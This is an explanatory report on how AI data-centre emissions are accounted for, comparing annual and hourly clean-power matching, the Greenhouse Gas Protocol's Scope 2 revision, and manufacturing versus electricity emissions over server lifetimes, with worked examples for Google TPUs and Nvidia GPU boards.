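Power stations of every kind feed a shared grid, so nobody can trace a wind farm's output to one data centre. Companies use energy attribute certificates to settle who may claim the clean electricity. Americans usually call these renewable energy certificates, and Europeans usually call them guarantees of origin. A registry issues one certificate for each megawatt-hour that a clean plant generates, and the plant's owner can sell it with the electricity or separately. The buyer then has the registry cancel the certificate so that no one else can use it.

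A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a contract to buy a plant's output at an agreed price, often for 10 to 20 years. In a physical PPA, the buyer takes the electricity through the grid. In a virtual PPA, the plant's owner sells the electricity on the open market, and the buyer and owner settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price. Both kinds usually include the plant's certificates. A certificate that a company buys without the electricity is "unbundled".

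An operator could run a server in Virginia that uses 40,000 kWh a year, including its share of cooling, and buy 40 unbundled certificates from a solar farm in Texas. As Schneider and colleagues explain, current accounting rules treat the United States and Canada as one market and let companies match purchases to consumption over a whole year. The operator can therefore report that the server runs on renewable power and causes no electricity emissions. At night the server still depends on whatever plants are supplying Virginia, and the Texas grid has only weak links to the rest of the country.

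According to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the Protocol's 2015 guidance on purchased electricity requires every company to publish a location-based total, which uses the average carbon intensity of its local grids. A company with contracts or certificates must also publish a market-based total, which reflects those purchases.

Market-based accounts sum to a grid's actual emissions only if customers don't also count clean power that others have claimed. Suppose a grid generates 100 GWh, of which 40 GWh is clean and 60 GWh comes from gas plants that emit 400 g/kWh. Emissions are 24,000 tonnes and the average intensity is 240 g/kWh. If some companies claim 30 GWh of the clean output, the remaining 70 GWh, called the residual mix, accounts for all the emissions and has an intensity of 343 g/kWh. If the other customers still use 240 g/kWh,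 they report only 16,800 tonnes, and no one reports the other 7,200 tonnes. Current rules allow them to use the grid average when no one has published a residual mix for the grid.

### Google's four figures

Schneider and colleagues show how much the choice of method matters for Google. They apply four carbon intensities for the company's 2023 electricity to a TPU v6e chip with its share of the host computer. The chip uses about 15,700 kWh over six years, an estimate based on power readings from Google's own machines.

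| Method | Intensity (g CO2e/kWh) | Emissions over six years (kg CO2e) | Compared with location-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 366 | 5,759 | |
| Market-based, annual matching | 135 | 2,141 | −63% |
| Hourly matching on the local grid | 212 | 3,305 | −43% |
| Hourly matching, only regions above 90% clean energy | 31 | about 509 | −91% |

The chip uses the same electricity in every row. (Multiplying this by the rounded intensities gives totals within about 4 per cent of the published ones.) The first three rows describe the same year and the same data centres, so their totals differ only because of accounting. The fall from 5,759 to 2,141 kg involves no change in the chip, the building or the power stations.

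The last row uses the same hourly method as the third for a cleaner supply, the average of the Google regions where clean energy already covered more than 90 per cent of consumption hour by hour. Schneider and colleagues use it to estimate what the chip would emit if all of Google's data centres reached that level. Some of these regions probably reached it partly because their local grid is clean, so an operator elsewhere might not reach 31 g/kWh by signing the same contracts.

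Google's purchases lower its location-based intensity by 231 g/kWh under annual matching but by only 154 g/kWh under hourly matching. The reduction is a third smaller because hourly matching counts only clean power generated in the same hour and on the same grid as Google's electricity use. All four totals also use the 2023 intensity for all six years, although both the grid and Google's contracts will change in that time.

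Schneider and colleagues prefer the location-based figure for comparing hardware, because purchases differ between operators and can hide differences between machines. A buyer choosing between two servers for the same site should also use the location-based figure. The market-based figure is useful for showing what the operator has bought, as long as the location-based one appears beside it.

Purchases lower the reported emissions of other AI operators by even more. In 2024, 100 AI facilities belonging to 30 companies used an estimated 54.3 TWh. Their average location-based intensity was about 375 g/kWh, or roughly 20.4 million tonnes of CO2e in total, while their market-based average was about 106 g/kWh, or roughly 5.7 million tonnes. Where a company published no usable purchasing data, as with xAI's sites on local grid power and on-site gas, the market-based estimate uses the location-based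 intensity. The market-based average would be lower still if every company had such data.

Matching energy use with clean power also leaves out much of a company's footprint. *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* (Holder, 2026) reports that the company's emissions rose despite the match. Company totals include emissions from vehicle fuel, construction and purchased equipment, which electricity certificates do not cover.

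### A solar contract, hour by hour

In simplified form, the two ways of matching are

$$E_{\text{annual}} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_h D_h - \sum_h C_h\Big) \times CI$$

$$E_{\text{hourly}} = \sum_h \max(0,\ D_h - C_h) \times CI_h$$

where $D_h$ is the electricity used in hour $h$, $C_h$ is the clean electricity bought from that hour's generation, and $CI$ is the intensity assigned to whatever remains unmatched. With annual matching, a surplus at noon cancels a shortfall at midnight. With hourly matching, the surplus earns nothing.

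Suppose a server and its share of the building draw a steady 5 kW, or 120 kWh a day, from a grid with a carbon intensity of 400 g/kWh at all hours. The operator contracts for solar power that arrives at 15 kW for eight hours a day, which is also 120 kWh. Under annual matching, the server counts as 100 per cent renewable. Under hourly matching, only the 40 kWh it uses during those eight hours counts, so the match is 33 per cent and the other 80 kWh causes 32 kg of emissions.

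Neither result measures the contract's effect on the grid's emissions, which depends on whether the solar farm is new and what its output replaces. The table shows four possibilities, in kilograms of CO2 a day.

| What the contract pays for | Location-based | Annual matching | Hourly matching | Change in grid emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solar farm that already exists | 48 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
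| A new solar farm that replaces gas power | 48 | 0 | 32 | −48 |
| A new solar farm, with half its output replacing other solar power | 48 | 0 | 32 | −24 |
| The same farm, with a battery that saves the surplus for the night | 48 | 0 | 0 | −48 |

The last row ignores battery losses and assumes that the stored power replaces gas. The first three contracts look identical under either method, although the first avoids no emissions and the second offsets all of the server's emissions. Only hourly matching gives the operator a reason to pay for the battery, which doubles the emissions saved on a grid that already has plenty of solar power at midday.

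### The case for annual matching

Annual matching requires little more than a year's electricity bills and a set of certificates, so both small companies and companies with offices in dozens of countries can do it. Hourly matching requires hourly readings from each site, certificates that record the hour of generation, and auditors who can check both.

The stronger argument for annual matching is that it helps finance new plants. A developer with a long contract can borrow more cheaply, because lenders know what the plant will earn. Annual matching lets a company sign such a contract wherever building is cheapest, and supporters expect easier rules to bring in more buyers. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's staff call this the "Market Expansion" theory, according to the minutes of a July meeting of the board that decides on its standards (GHG Protocol, *Independent Standard Board*, 2026).

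Location can matter more than timing. In Cote and Sun's simulation, marginal intensity was nearly eight times as high in a group of mountain states as in the Northwest. If a new solar farm avoids emissions at these marginal rates, a data centre in the Northwest would cut emissions far more by paying for a farm in the mountain states than for one nearby. A strict local rule could credit the data centre only for the nearby farm.

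Some critics of hourly matching therefore want companies to report the emissions their investments avoid. Gavin McCormick of WattTime, a non-profit that publishes marginal emissions data, told Trellis in *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul* that this would be cheaper and more effective. But such reporting would rely on marginal intensities, which nobody can measure directly.

An hourly score can be misleading too. RECS, an association for the certificate market, points out that two companies could both report a 50 per cent hourly match even if one bought clean power when it was scarce and the other only when it was plentiful. The first company's purchases would be harder to make and would probably do more for the grid.

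### The case for hourly, local matching

Solar panels generate nothing at night, when a training cluster draws about as much power as it does at noon. GHG Protocol centres its case for hourly matching on this mismatch. It argues that an inventory should describe electricity the company could have used, which excludes solar power at midnight and power from a grid not connected to the company's own.

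Annual matching works poorly for AI servers because many of them run day and night. Solar panels can cover much of the demand of a shop that opens from nine to five, but an operator with a constant load also needs wind, storage, hydropower, nuclear or geothermal power. Annual matching gives the operator no reason to pay extra for them.

Modelling results mostly support hourly matching. Schneider and colleagues cite several studies in which local, hourly matching cut grid emissions more than annual matching did, even when companies matched less than 100 per cent of their consumption. Hourly matching also sped up the development of new technology. Annual matching typically has little effect on emissions in such models, because wind and solar power are now cheap enough that developers would have built many of the plants without the extra demand for certificates. Hourly matching requires companies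 to match the electricity they use at night as well, which creates demand for plants that the market would not otherwise have supplied.

This evidence is good on the direction of the effect but weaker on its size. The result depends on what the model assumes developers would build anyway, and a model of a grid with little solar power would probably show a smaller advantage. Schneider and colleagues also work for Google, which has aimed since 2020 to run on clean energy every hour on every grid where it operates. Google has invested in certificates that record the hour of generation, and *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes its plans to use more of them.

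### Additionality

A purchase is additional if the clean plant would not have been built or kept running without it. This question decides whether a contract belongs in the first row of the solar table or in one of the others. If $a$ is the probability that the plant depends on the purchase, the expected saving is

$$\text{Emissions avoided} = a \times C \times CI_{\text{marginal}}$$

where $C$ is the clean electricity bought and $CI_{\text{marginal}}$ is the intensity of the power it replaces. With 120 kWh a day, a marginal intensity of 400 g/kWh and a one-in-four chance that the solar farm depends on the contract, the expected saving is 12 kg a day. The server's annual market-based total is still zero.

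Nobody can observe what would have happened without the contract, so accounting rules need an indirect test. One option is to accept only recently built plants. An age limit is easy to check, but it admits new plants that would have been built anyway and excludes old nuclear plants that might close without a buyer. Another test is whether the company signed before construction began and whether the developer needed the contract to get a loan. This test addresses the contract's effect more directly, but auditors would have to judge each case.

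Hourly matching does not guarantee additionality. A data centre that buys certificates from a 50-year-old hydroelectric dam on its own grid could match close to 100 per cent of its consumption in every hour without changing any power station's output. If the dam's power used to count towards other customers' supply, their carbon intensity should rise by the same amount.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's draft rules would close part of this gap. They define "standard supply service" as generation that customers already have to pay for through their supplier, including many publicly owned dams and nuclear plants. Each customer could claim its share of that power, but no company could buy other customers' shares. Companies could still buy and claim power from an old plant that sells freely on the market.

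### Where the Scope 2 revision stands

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's 2015 rules still apply in December 2026, and they accept annual matching. The organization began revising them in 2022. In July 2025 its board voted ten to one to send the proposed market-based rules to public consultation (GHG Protocol, *Summary of ISB Meeting*, 2026). The consultation ran from October 2025 to the end of January 2026.

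| | Current rules | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Purchases match consumption over the year | Large organisations match every hour, smaller ones may keep annual matching |
| Place | Anywhere in a broad market, such as the US and Canada | The plant could plausibly deliver power to the consumer |
| Unmatched electricity | Residual mix, or the grid average if there is none | Residual mix, or an intensity for fossil power |
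| Existing long-term contracts | Count | May continue to count under a "legacy clause" |
| Location-based total | Average intensity of the grid | The most precise intensity that is free, public and credible |

The consultation on the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 accounting drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and most did not support hourly matching as drafted. Trellis reports that 22 per cent of respondents, but only 12 per cent of businesses, strongly favoured it. *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback* (Nellissery and Todea, 2026), an article for Canadian buyers of renewable power, reports that about 70 per cent gave it low support or none and that support for protecting existing contracts was almost universal.

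These percentages depend on who replied as well as on the merits of the proposal. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62 per cent of the responses, and many of them would bear the cost. Opposition was strongest among companies and industry groups, and in the Americas and East and South-East Asia. The most common objections were that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy, that it would be hard to administer and audit, and that it should be optional. Apple, Amazon and the equipment maker Schneider Electric have warned that tougher rules would slow companies' move to clean power.

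Support was higher among data providers and the organisations that run emissions reporting programmes, while campaign groups and academics were split. Large AI operators also disagree, with Google favouring the kind of matching that Amazon has warned against. Stone reports in *'No longer fit for purpose'* that a group of 13 investors with more than $1.2 trillion in assets has also called for an update. In June 2026 several global businesses joined a coalition to promote round-the-clock carbon-free electricity, according to BusinessGreen's *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition* (2026).

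The board changed direction in July 2026, when a supermajority of members backed two separate market-based measures in an informal poll. One would follow the "Three Pillars" theory and require clean power from the same hour and area as the electricity use, and from additional plants. The other would keep annual matching with wide or no geographic limits. Companies could make different claims under each measure. The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both, could choose between them, or would have to report only the stricter one.

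A technical working group was due to take up the details in September. The next public consultation is not expected before the second quarter of 2027, and Trellis reports that it is unclear whether there will be another separate draft of the Scope 2 rules. The final version is planned for 2028.

The Science Based Targets initiative, another standard-setter, may affect companies sooner. It approves companies' climate targets, and its new net-zero standard makes hourly matching optional for now. But it will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*. A company could keep its annual claim but would also have to publish the lower hourly percentage.

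### What would change for AI operators

The largest cloud companies would probably be above any threshold for hourly matching. Google's reported intensity for 2023 would have been 57 per cent higher under its own hourly method (212 g/kWh instead of 135), which gives a rough idea of the effect on these companies' accounts. The increase could be much larger for a company that relies on cheap certificates from distant solar farms.

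The proposed rules would not reproduce Google's result exactly. They could raise the total by assigning unmatched electricity the carbon intensity of fossil generation, while the legacy clause could lower it by keeping older contracts in the accounts. An operator that signed many long PPAs before the change might report almost the same emissions for years.

Operators would also choose sites and contracts differently. A new campus in a region with hydropower or steady wind would be easier to match than one that depends on solar power, and batteries would start to lower reported emissions. Flexible work, such as batch inference, could become more valuable because operators could improve their hourly score by moving it into hours with contracted clean power. Where the grid already has spare clean power at night, moving work from night to those contracted hours could improve the score but increase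 real emissions.

If the board keeps its two-measure plan, a single server could have three official carbon intensities, one based on its grid, one on hourly purchases and one on annual purchases. Anyone quoting a footprint would need to say which one they used. Operators may be delaying some purchases until they know the rules. John Powers, a former executive at Schneider Electric, told Trellis that fewer companies had signed wind and solar contracts in 2026, partly because of this uncertainty and partly because demand from data-centre companies had pushed up prices.

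### The COP31 pledge

Governments have so far asked less of AI operators than the accounting proposals would require. On 16 November 2026, the Turkish presidency and the UN's telecommunications agency launched a voluntary pledge on AI at COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya (ITU, 2026). Its first signatories include governments, companies, research institutions and civil society groups.

COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* notes that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. Signatories agree to actions such as increasing the share of AI infrastructure that runs on "zero- and low-emission energy", connecting data centres to the grid in ways that meet the new demand sustainably, and supporting better reporting of AI's environmental effects. Governments can also choose optional commitments, including asking AI providers to progressively disclose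 their energy and environmental data and requiring AI infrastructure to run on clean power.

Under its text, the pledge creates no new obligations, and each signatory applies it according to its own circumstances. ITU says signatories will review progress at each year's climate summit until 2030. Before the launch, WRI's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) called for more accountability. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) describes campaigners' plans to protest in many European countries for an immediate moratorium on large data centres.

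The commitments on clean power include no target and no method for counting purchases. An operator could increase its share of clean energy by building a solar farm with batteries beside its data centre, or by buying certificates from an old dam on another grid.

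## Service life and the share of emissions from manufacturing

Clean power can lower a server's use-phase emissions, but not its embodied emissions, which occur only once. The longer the server stays in service, the larger the share of its total emissions that comes from electricity.

Suppose making, transporting and disposing of a server emits $M$ kilograms of CO2e, and its electricity emits $U$ kilograms a year. After $t$ years the total is $M + Ut$, and the use-phase share is

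$$s(t) = \frac{Ut}{M + Ut}$$

Use overtakes manufacturing when this share passes one half, at

$$t^* = \frac{M}{U}$$

This crossover time is short for a busy machine on a carbon-heavy grid and long for a lightly used one on a clean grid.

### From 24 days to eight years

NVIDIA estimates that making one HGX H100 board, which holds eight GPUs, emits 1,312 kg CO2e. At its typical power of 5.6 kW, the board uses 134.4 kWh a day. On a grid at 400 g/kWh, that electricity causes 53.8 kg of emissions a day, so emissions from use exceed those from manufacturing after about 24 days. At 30 g/kWh, it causes 4.0 kg a day, and reaching that point takes 325 days.

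Those times cover the board alone, without the CPUs, main memory, fans or building. They are also based on the board drawing 5.6 kW day and night. If it averaged half that, both times would double.

Manufacturing the newer HGX B200 board emits 2,274 kg, 73 per cent more than the H100 board. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside each GPU, accounts for most of the increase, and its share of the total rose from 42 to 49 per cent. Because the B200 board is much faster, NVIDIA calculates that manufacturing emissions per computation fell by 24 per cent, from 0.66 to 0.50 g per 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The company's post also describes reductions in emissions from memory, chips and cooling parts, but these are reductions per computation, and emissions from all three rose per board.

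A complete machine takes much longer to reach the crossover. Schneider and colleagues put the embodied emissions of Google's TPU v6e at 692 kg per chip: 323 kg for the TPU itself, 260 kg for its share of the host computer and 109 kg for its share of constructing the data centre. The table applies three of Google's carbon intensities to the chip's measured average power: the location-based figure (366 g/kWh), the market-based figure (135 g/kWh) and the hourly figure for Google's cleanest regions (31 g/kWh).

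| Years in service | Use share at 366 g/kWh | At 135 g/kWh | At 31 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 34% | 11% |
| 3 | 81% | 61% | 27% |
| 6 | 89% | 76% | 42% |
| 10 | 93% | 84% | 55% |
| Crossover time | 0.7 years | 1.9 years | 8.2 years |

At 31 g/kWh, electricity does not overtake manufacturing within the six years that Google assumes its machines last.

Even at 366 g/kWh, operating emissions take 263 days to equal embodied emissions, about ten times as long as for the H100 board on the same grid. One reason is that embodied emissions per chip are 4.2 times as high, mainly because Google's figure includes the host and the building. The other is that each chip uses less power, about 300 W including cooling and idle time, compared with 700 W per GPU for an H100 board while running.

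### Why published shares disagree

Schneider and colleagues put the share of emissions from use at about 90 per cent with location-based accounting and 70 per cent with market-based accounting. The totals for their five TPU models give 89 to 91 per cent and 74 to 80 per cent, so the 70 per cent figure is lower than any of the five. If every data centre ran on 90 per cent clean energy, matched hour by hour, the use share of a v6e would fall to about 40 per cent. If chip factories also reached that level, manufacturing emissions would fall too, and the use share would rise to around 50 per cent.

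In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) took apart one Nvidia A100 GPU card, measured its chips and dissolved ground-up samples in acid to find out which elements it contained. They estimate that making, shipping and disposing of the card emits 141 kg CO2e. They assume that it runs at its full 400 W for three years.

On these assumptions, electricity causes 86.9 per cent of the emissions from training the language model BLOOM in France and 96.8 per cent of those from training OpenAI's GPT-4 in Iowa, so the 96 per cent in the study's abstract refers to GPT-4. The GPU-hour figure for GPT-4 is an unofficial estimate, but an error in it would not change the share, because electricity and manufacturing emissions both scale with GPU-hours. The share is higher for GPT-4 because Iowa's electricity is more carbon-intensive. The study uses 90 g/kWh for France, and its GPT-4 result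 implies about 400 g/kWh for Iowa.

In the earlier BLOOM study by Luccioni and colleagues, electricity also accounts for 87 per cent of emissions from the GPU cards alone, although the inputs differ. The cleaner French grid, at 57 g/kWh, lowers electricity's share, while the assumed six-year life raises it. In the study's wider total, which includes the rest of the equipment, the share is 78 per cent.

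At the other extreme, d'Orgeval, Assoumou and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon Footprint of AI Data Centers*, find that electricity causes 29 per cent of the emissions of an AI data centre in France, and manufacturing 70 per cent. They assessed a 3.6 MW design from the equipment maker Schneider Electric over 20 years, with servers replaced every five years. The design includes H100 servers, ordinary servers, storage, cooling, power equipment and the building.

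The 29 and 87 per cent results are both for France, so the country's clean grid cannot explain the gap between them. The table below shows the steps from one to the other. It uses a round 50 g/kWh for French electricity because d'Orgeval and colleagues do not report the intensity they used.

| Case | Use share |
|---|---|
| One A100 card at full power for three years, 90 g/kWh | 87% |
| The same card at 50 g/kWh | 79% |
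| The same card at 50 g/kWh for five years | 86% |
| Google's v6e machine at its average power, 50 g/kWh for five years | 49% |
| The data centre of d'Orgeval and colleagues | 29% |

The effects of the grid and the service life nearly cancel out. The largest drop in electricity's share of emissions comes from replacing the A100 card with Google's machine, and most of that drop is due to the chips. Making a v6e emits more than twice as much carbon as making the A100 card, and the v6e draws 153 W on average, compared with the 400 W assumed for the A100. Adding the host computer changes the share much less because the host adds both electricity use and manufacturing emissions.

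The remaining drop to 29 per cent probably comes from the manufacturing figures for the servers, together with the ordinary servers and storage in the design. Load does not explain it, because D'Orgeval and colleagues assume that components run at their thermal design power 60 per cent of the time, which is more than Google's machines average. The building explains little of it, because their results for longer server lives imply that servers cause about four-fifths of the manufacturing emissions. At 50 g/kWh, the published split implies roughly 4 tonnes of server manufacturing emissions for each kilowatt of average power, about twice the ratio for Google's machine. D'Orgeval and colleagues found no manufacturer's footprint for a server with GPUs, so they built their figure from published estimates of emissions per unit of chip area.

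Schneider and colleagues cite six public assessments of ordinary servers, with embodied emissions ranging from 423 to 15,593 kg. Their own measurements of TPUs use Google's design and supplier data, which makes them better evidence than a calculation from chip area, but only for TPUs. Earlier work on Meta's servers took its manufacturing figure from a 2019 Apple Mac Pro and estimated that embodied emissions were about half the total after counting renewable energy purchases.

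*Green500* (2026) reports that manufacturing an entire cluster, with 80 servers and their network, storage and spare parts, emitted 387.2 tonnes. Spread over a planned six years of constant use, that is 23 g per GPU-hour, which implies 320 GPUs and about 1,210 kg for each. NVIDIA's figure for the H100 board is only 164 kg per GPU. Both figures could be right, because the board is a small part of a cluster.

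The same paper puts electricity emissions at 40 to 500 g per GPU-hour, depending on the grid. Electricity use then accounts for 63 to 96 per cent of total emissions, and manufacturing for the rest. The paper describes embodied emissions as 10 to 60 per cent of use-phase emissions, but its embodied figure of 23 g per GPU-hour is only about 5 per cent of 500 g.

There is good evidence that electricity use accounts for around 90 per cent or more of the lifetime emissions of an AI server that is busy most of the time on an average American or German grid. On a very clean grid, the share could be from a third to almost nine-tenths, depending mostly on the load and on whose manufacturing data the analyst uses.

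### Why a company's accounts show a lower use share

Annual company accounts are a poor source for the share of a server's emissions that comes from its use. Hardware manufacturing caused about 32 per cent of Google's reported emissions in 2023, while Schneider and colleagues attribute about 25 per cent of an AI machine's market-based life-cycle emissions to manufacturing. Google's total also covers phones, offices and other equipment, but the biggest difference is that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol requires a company to report all of a machine's manufacturing emissions in the year it buys the machine, whereas a life-cycle assessment spreads them over the years of service.

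The effect is large in a growing fleet. With market-based accounting, electricity causes 76 per cent of a v6e's emissions over six years but only 34 per cent in the first year. If a company doubled its number of machines every year, half of them would always be new, and electricity's share in its annual accounts would be about 51 per cent. That share would rise when growth slowed, even if the machines stayed the same.

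### When a replacement pays

Replacing a server early causes new manufacturing emissions, so it reduces the total only if the new machine saves enough electricity. Suppose the existing machines use $W$ kilowatt-hours a year, including their share of the building. New ones could do the same work with a fraction $g$ less electricity, and making them emits $M_{\text{new}}$ kilograms. The time needed to recover those emissions is

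$$T = \frac{1000 \times M_{\text{new}}}{g \times W \times CI}$$

where $CI$ is the carbon intensity in grams per kilowatt-hour. Replacement pays if the new machines stay in service for longer than $T$. For a service life of $L$ years, the smallest gain that pays is

$$g_{\min} = \frac{1000 \times M_{\text{new}}}{L \times W \times CI}$$

The emissions from making the old machine do not appear in either formula. They have already occurred, and keeping the machine cannot undo them.

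If the new machine has about the same manufacturing emissions and capacity as the old one, $g_{\min}$ is the crossover time divided by the service life. For a machine like the v6e with a six-year life, the new model would have to save at least 12 per cent of the electricity at 366 g/kWh and 32 per cent at 135 g/kWh. At 31 g/kWh it would have to save 136 per cent, which is impossible.

However, new accelerators often do the work of several old ones, which spreads their manufacturing emissions over more work. We can test this on real chips with Google's data. The table uses the embodied emissions and electricity per 10<sup>18</sup> operations that Schneider and colleagues report, and assumes the new chips serve for six years.

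| Replacement | Embodied emissions of the new chip | Electricity saved | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4i (2020) by v6e (2024) | 38 g | 1.67 kWh | 23 g/kWh |
| v5e (2023) by v6e (2024) | 38 g | 1.30 kWh | 29 g/kWh |
| v4 (2020) by v5p (2023) | 58 g | 0.28 kWh | about 200 g/kWh |

Replacing a TPU v4i with a v6e lowers total emissions almost anywhere, even counting those from manufacturing the new chip. Replacing a v4 with a v5p lowers them at Google's location-based carbon intensity but not at its market-based one. Because replacement changes electricity use, the grid's marginal intensity is a better guide than either of these figures.

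### Extending server lives from 5 to 7.5 years

D'Orgeval and colleagues calculated what their data centre would save if its servers lasted 7.5 years instead of five. The break-even gain in the table is how much more energy-efficient newer servers would have to be to cancel that saving, assuming that manufacturing them causes the same emissions as manufacturing the existing ones.

| Electricity | Emissions saved over 20 years | Break-even gain |
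|---|---|---|
| France | 19% | 45.7% |
| European average | 8% | 9.7% |
| Germany | 5% | 6.1% |

A longer service life saves the same amount of manufacturing emissions in all three places. The saving is a smaller percentage of total emissions in Germany because electricity makes the total there 3.7 times as large.

The French results are inconsistent. If electricity causes 29 per cent of emissions, electricity use would have to fall by about 66 per cent to cancel a saving of 19 per cent of the total, but the published break-even is 45.7 per cent. That break-even would be consistent with electricity causing about 42 per cent of emissions. The German figures are consistent. The French break-even is several times the German one on either calculation.

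These thresholds also depend on how quickly hardware improves. In a steadily renewed fleet, the average server is 2.5 years old if the service life is 5 years and 3.75 years old if it is 7.5 years. Extending the life therefore puts the average server about 15 months further behind new hardware. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede (2025), in *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres*, assume that efficiency improves by 17 per cent a year, which would cut electricity per unit of work by about 18 per cent in 15 months. At that rate, replacing servers every five years would be better in Germany and on the European average grid, but keeping them longer would be better in France.

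### The service life with the lowest emissions

An operator who replaces servers often causes more manufacturing emissions, and one who keeps them for a long time uses more electricity than necessary. Some service life in between gives the lowest total. If the electricity needed for a fixed amount of work falls by a fraction $b$ each year, yearly emissions are roughly

$$\frac{M}{L} + U\left(1 + \frac{bL}{2}\right)$$

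The first term is manufacturing spread over the service life. The second is electricity, which is higher than for the newest machines because the average server is $L/2$ years old. The sum is lowest at

$$L_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{\frac{2t^*}{b}}$$

where $t^*$ is the crossover time. Because of the square root, a grid four times as clean only doubles the best service life.

For a v6e machine, if electricity per unit of work falls by 15 per cent a year, the formula gives a service life of about three years at 366 g/kWh, five at 135 g/kWh and ten at 31 g/kWh. These values are rough because efficiency improves unevenly. Electricity per operation fell by 66 per cent between the v4i and the v6e, but by only 15 per cent between the v4 and the v5p. The formula also assumes that manufacturing emissions per unit of work stay constant. If they fall, earlier replacement becomes more attractive.

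Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede reached a similar result with a more detailed model of scientific computing centres. The model covers 20 years and includes the building, growth in capacity and changes in the grid. Its servers have two CPUs and no GPUs, and run at 80 per cent load. At a centre in Umeå, Sweden, with a grid carbon intensity of 17 g/kWh, emissions are lowest when servers are kept for about ten years. At a centre in Taipei, Taiwan, at 642 g/kWh, replacing servers sooner lowers emissions, although the difference between keeping them for two years and for five is small.

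On a clean grid, the amount of storage can determine whether manufacturing or operation accounts for more of a server's lifetime emissions. Making the modelled server emits 1,200 kg CO2e with a 0.5 TB solid-state drive and 2,042 kg with 10 TB. With the larger drive, operating emissions take about five years to equal manufacturing emissions at 40 g/kWh, roughly the French level, and ten years at 20 g/kWh.

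Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede suggest that data centres on clean grids could reuse servers retired by those on carbon-heavy grids. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which describes running a large language model on discarded data-centre GPUs, counts no new manufacturing emissions for second-hand hardware. This is reasonable if the GPUs would otherwise have been scrapped, but if another buyer would have used them and has to buy new ones instead, reuse does not avoid any manufacturing.

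Two other models support the general pattern. *ReGate* (2025) finds that four years is the best service life for AI chips generating text with Llama 3.1 405B, at a grid carbon intensity of 62.4 g/kWh and 60 per cent utilisation. *CarbonSim* (2026) finds that new hardware may never offset its manufacturing emissions when the workload is light or the grid is clean.

### Six years of upgrades on a local server

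*Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) looks back at the period from 2021 to 2026, whereas most studies of replacement have to rely on guesses about how hardware will improve. The researchers trained an image classifier on a small server with various Nvidia GPUs and measured the server's electricity use at the plug. They then calculated the emissions of several upgrade plans for a server and GPU bought in 2019.

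The table shows totals in kilograms of CO2e for a server in Germany that processes the same number of images every day. The original GPU would be busy 30 per cent of the time under the light workload and 90 per cent under the heavy one. The server is off when it has no work, except in the last row.

| Plan | Light workload | Heavy workload |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 2019 GPU | 1,956 | 3,872 |
| Replace the GPU in 2021 | 1,958 | 3,373 |
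| Replace the GPU in 2021 and 2024 | 2,146 | 3,482 |
| Replace the whole server both times | 4,506 | 5,842 |
| Keep the GPU but never update the software | 2,409 | 5,232 |
| Keep the GPU and leave the server on | 3,213 | 4,490 |

Making the first replacement GPU emits 253 kg. Under the light workload, it saves 251 kg of emissions from electricity, so the upgrade almost breaks even. Under the heavy workload, it saves 752 kg. Making the second replacement emits 227 kg, and it saves only 118 kg even under the heavy workload, partly because it has just three years to offset its manufacturing emissions. Replacing the rest of the server adds 2,360 kg and saves no electricity in this calculation.

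Simple habits affected emissions as much as new hardware did. Under the light workload, leaving the server on raised emissions by 64 per cent. Failing to update PyTorch, the software used for training, raised them by 23 per cent under the light workload and 35 per cent under the heavy one.

All of these savings assume that users do no more work after an upgrade. López-Rauhut and colleagues also modelled users who keep each new GPU busy 90 per cent of the time. Compared with a constant heavy workload, this raised emissions by 4.7 tonnes in Germany and 8.9 tonnes in Poland. The upgrades had saved at most about 1.2 tonnes in Poland. Economists call this a rebound effect, and it is likely to be strong in AI, where operators usually buy faster hardware to do more computing.

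The results do not apply directly to a large data centre. The server has one GPU and no separate cooling system, and the manufacturing figures are meant only to show the order of magnitude. For an eight-GPU server that runs all day, the energy saved by a more efficient replacement would offset the emissions from manufacturing it much sooner.

### How long AI servers last

Few operators have published retirement records for AI servers, so most studies assume a service life.

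| Study | Service life | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Falk and colleagues | 3 years | Data from large computing clusters |
| D'Orgeval and colleagues | 5 years | Indicative lifetime |
| Smith and colleagues | 5 years | Typical lifetimes reported by market analysts |
| Schneider and colleagues | 6 years | Assumption in line with earlier findings |
| *Green500* | 6 years | The operator's commitment for one cluster |

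Smith and colleagues cite industry experts who report high early failure rates and service lives of one to three years in some AI deployments. They also cite clear evidence of AI servers running for more than five years. Both can be true, and their model needs only the average service life. Suppose an operator plans to keep its servers for five years, but each year 9 per cent of those still running fail and are not repaired. The average service life is then about four years, although more than 60 per cent of the servers last all five.

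Falk and colleagues point out that sustained heat makes chips age faster, so an operator that keeps its GPUs busy may also have to replace them sooner. But low average utilisation does not necessarily protect GPUs, because a training job heats a GPU to its limit even if it was idle for a long time beforehand.

Company accounts are weak evidence of how long servers stay in use. In financial filings, companies state a useful life over which they spread the cost of their servers. This is a forecast used to calculate profit, and it often covers all servers together. A company can keep using a server after its accounting value reaches zero, or retire it earlier and write off the remaining value. A change in the stated useful life therefore does not show that companies are keeping servers for more or less time.

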